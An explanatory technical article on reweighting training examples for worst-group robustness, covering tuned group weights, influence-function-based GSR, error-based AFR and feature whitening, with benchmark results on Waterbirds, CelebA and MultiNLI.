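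Counting principal components is also hard to justify in theory. With more examples than features, unpenalized least squares gives the same predictions after any invertible rescaling of the features, but rescaling can greatly change the count.

The theory also assumes equal noise in every direction. Its two classes have no second attribute, so it doesn't give weights for four groups. As a rough illustration, we can apply it to the 4,267 non-blond women and 91 blond men in half of CelebA's validation split. The relative weight on blond men would rise from 47 to 48 if three features mattered, and to 103 if 100 did.

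### Why smaller weights can be better

In *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual weights tend to be too large for small groups when data are limited. They aim to minimize the average loss on a population with known group shares, rather than the error in the worst class.

They show this with a linear regression on two groups that have the same slopes but different intercepts, $a_0$ and $a_1$. The model can have only one intercept. Giving the groups equal total weight puts it halfway between $a_0$ and $a_1$, which is ideal if the groups will be equally common in future. But unequal weights on the examples also make the fit noisier. If the smaller group has a share $\pi$ of the data, the best compromise is to give it a share of the total weight of approximately

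$$p^*=\frac{\frac12+\eta\,\pi}{1+\eta},\qquad \eta=\frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n(a_1-a_0)^2\,\pi(1-\pi)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. As $n$ grows, $\eta$ approaches zero and $p^*$ approaches one half.

The earlier example has 1,000 examples, 100 features and 10% of the data in the smaller group. If $\sigma^2$ and the difference between the intercepts are both 1, then $\eta$ is about 1.12 and $p^*$ is about 29%. Each example in the smaller group should then have about 3.6 times the weight of one in the larger group, instead of 9 times.

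This is consistent with the weight of 17, because the two results are for different goals. Even in the model Stromberg and colleagues use, a smaller weight gives a lower average error. In the first row of the table of errors, the average over the two classes is 5.0% with a weight of 17 and 4.2% with a weight of 9. It would be 4.0% with a weight of 6.

In practice, Holstege and colleagues learn the group weights from data. They start from the usual weights and fit a last layer, then adjust the weights to reduce the loss on a separate validation set, and repeat. The validation loss can be either the average over groups or the loss of the worst group. They tested both on last layers, with these mean worst-group accuracies over five runs:

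| Benchmark | Usual weights | Weights tuned for average loss | Weights tuned for worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 82.6% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| CelebA | 85.7% | 87.0% | 89.7% |
| MultiNLI | 72.1% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

The Waterbirds figures are lower than in most other papers partly because Holstege and colleagues split the data at random, which leaves the validation set as imbalanced as the training set. The gains are evidence that the usual weights weren't the best, but we can't tell from accuracies alone whether those weights were too large or too small.

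As the theory predicts, the gain on CelebA grew as the amount of data fell, peaking at about 10% of the original amount. It was smaller at 5%, probably because the validation set was too small to tune the weights reliably.

Holstege and colleagues also tuned how many examples downsampling keeps from each group. This raised worst-group accuracy from 81.9% to 85.5% on Waterbirds and from 73.1% to 74.2% on MultiNLI, but lowered it from 87.6% to 83.3% on CelebA. Before any tuning, downsampling was 1.9 points ahead of upweighting on CelebA and 1.0 point ahead on MultiNLI, but 0.6 points behind on Waterbirds.

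### Learning a weight for every example

Weights can also differ within a group. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* introduces a method called GSR that learns a separate weight for every example. It sets aside 10% of the training data, which don't need group labels, for refitting the last layer. Half of the validation split, with group labels, then guides the weights:

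1. Fit a last layer to the weighted examples with an L2 penalty.
2. Estimate how a small increase in each example's weight would change the loss of each group in the labeled data.
3. Increase the weights of examples that would reduce these losses and decrease the others, paying most attention to the groups with the highest loss.
4. Repeat 50 to 100 times and keep the head that does best on the other half of the validation split.

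The estimate in step 2 is an influence function. For example $i$ and group $g$, it is

$$-\nabla L_g^{T}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i.$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell_i$ is the direction in which the example's loss increases fastest, so the example pushes the head in the opposite direction. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse converts that push into a change in the head's parameters. Multiplying by $\nabla L_g$ gives the resulting change in the group's loss. Inverting $H$ would be impractical for a whole network but takes little compute for a last layer, and the complete procedure took 5 to 15 minutes on each benchmark.

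| Benchmark | WGA, DFR | WGA, GSR | WGA, GSR without $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.9% | 92.9% | 87.5% |
| CelebA | 88.3% | 87.0% | 86.3% |
| MultiNLI | 74.7% | 78.5% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (overlapping groups) | 70.1% | 71.7% | 68.9% |

In the best GSR heads, minority groups gained weight during training, but the groups' total weights did not become equal. Hill and colleagues cite this work for the finding that the best balance on MultiNLI gives the majority groups more than an equal share, and use it to explain why their own worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the retraining set approached perfect balance. Holstege and colleagues gained four points on MultiNLI by changing only the group weights, which also suggests that equal weights aren't ideal there.

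We can't attribute GSR's whole gain on MultiNLI to unequal group weights. GSR also varies the weights within groups, and it fits its head to held-out training data, whereas DFR uses validation data.

Varying the weights within groups clearly helps when some class labels are wrong. Flipping up to 40% of the class labels in the refitting data lowered GSR's worst-group accuracy only slightly. On Waterbirds, GSR gave almost all the mislabeled minority examples weights close to zero, whereas ordinary upweighting would give them the same large weight as the rest of their group.

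### Weights from the first model's errors

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which Shikai Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need group labels to calculate its weights. It gives more weight to examples on which the original network did badly. As Hill and colleagues describe it, the weight of example $i$ is proportional to

$$\beta_{y_i}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the original network gave to the correct class, and $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of examples in that class. The user chooses $\gamma$. If $\gamma=0$, only the class sizes matter and AFR is ordinary upweighting by class. If $\gamma=4$, an example to which the network gave a 5% probability of being in its correct class has about 37 times the weight of one in the same class with 95%.

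Hill and colleagues argue that AFR works by implicitly balancing the groups, because the original network makes most of its errors on minority examples. RAD-UW relies on the same idea but gives all its marked examples the same weight, while AFR's weights vary smoothly. In both methods, a majority example that is hard or mislabeled also gets a large weight, and a minority example that the first model classifies confidently and correctly gets a small one.

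*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) tests AFR and DFR with and without whitening, which makes the features uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. It doesn't compare downsampling with upweighting under matched conditions. An L2 penalty normally favours combinations of features with high variance, which may include spurious ones such as the background, and whitening removes this preference.

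With class balancing alone, whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points compared with unprocessed features. It also helped DFR and AFR on Waterbirds, but made no statistically significant difference to either on CelebA or MultiNLI. Comparisons of balancing methods should therefore use the same feature scaling, because scaling alone can change the results by more than most of the differences between downsampling and upweighting.
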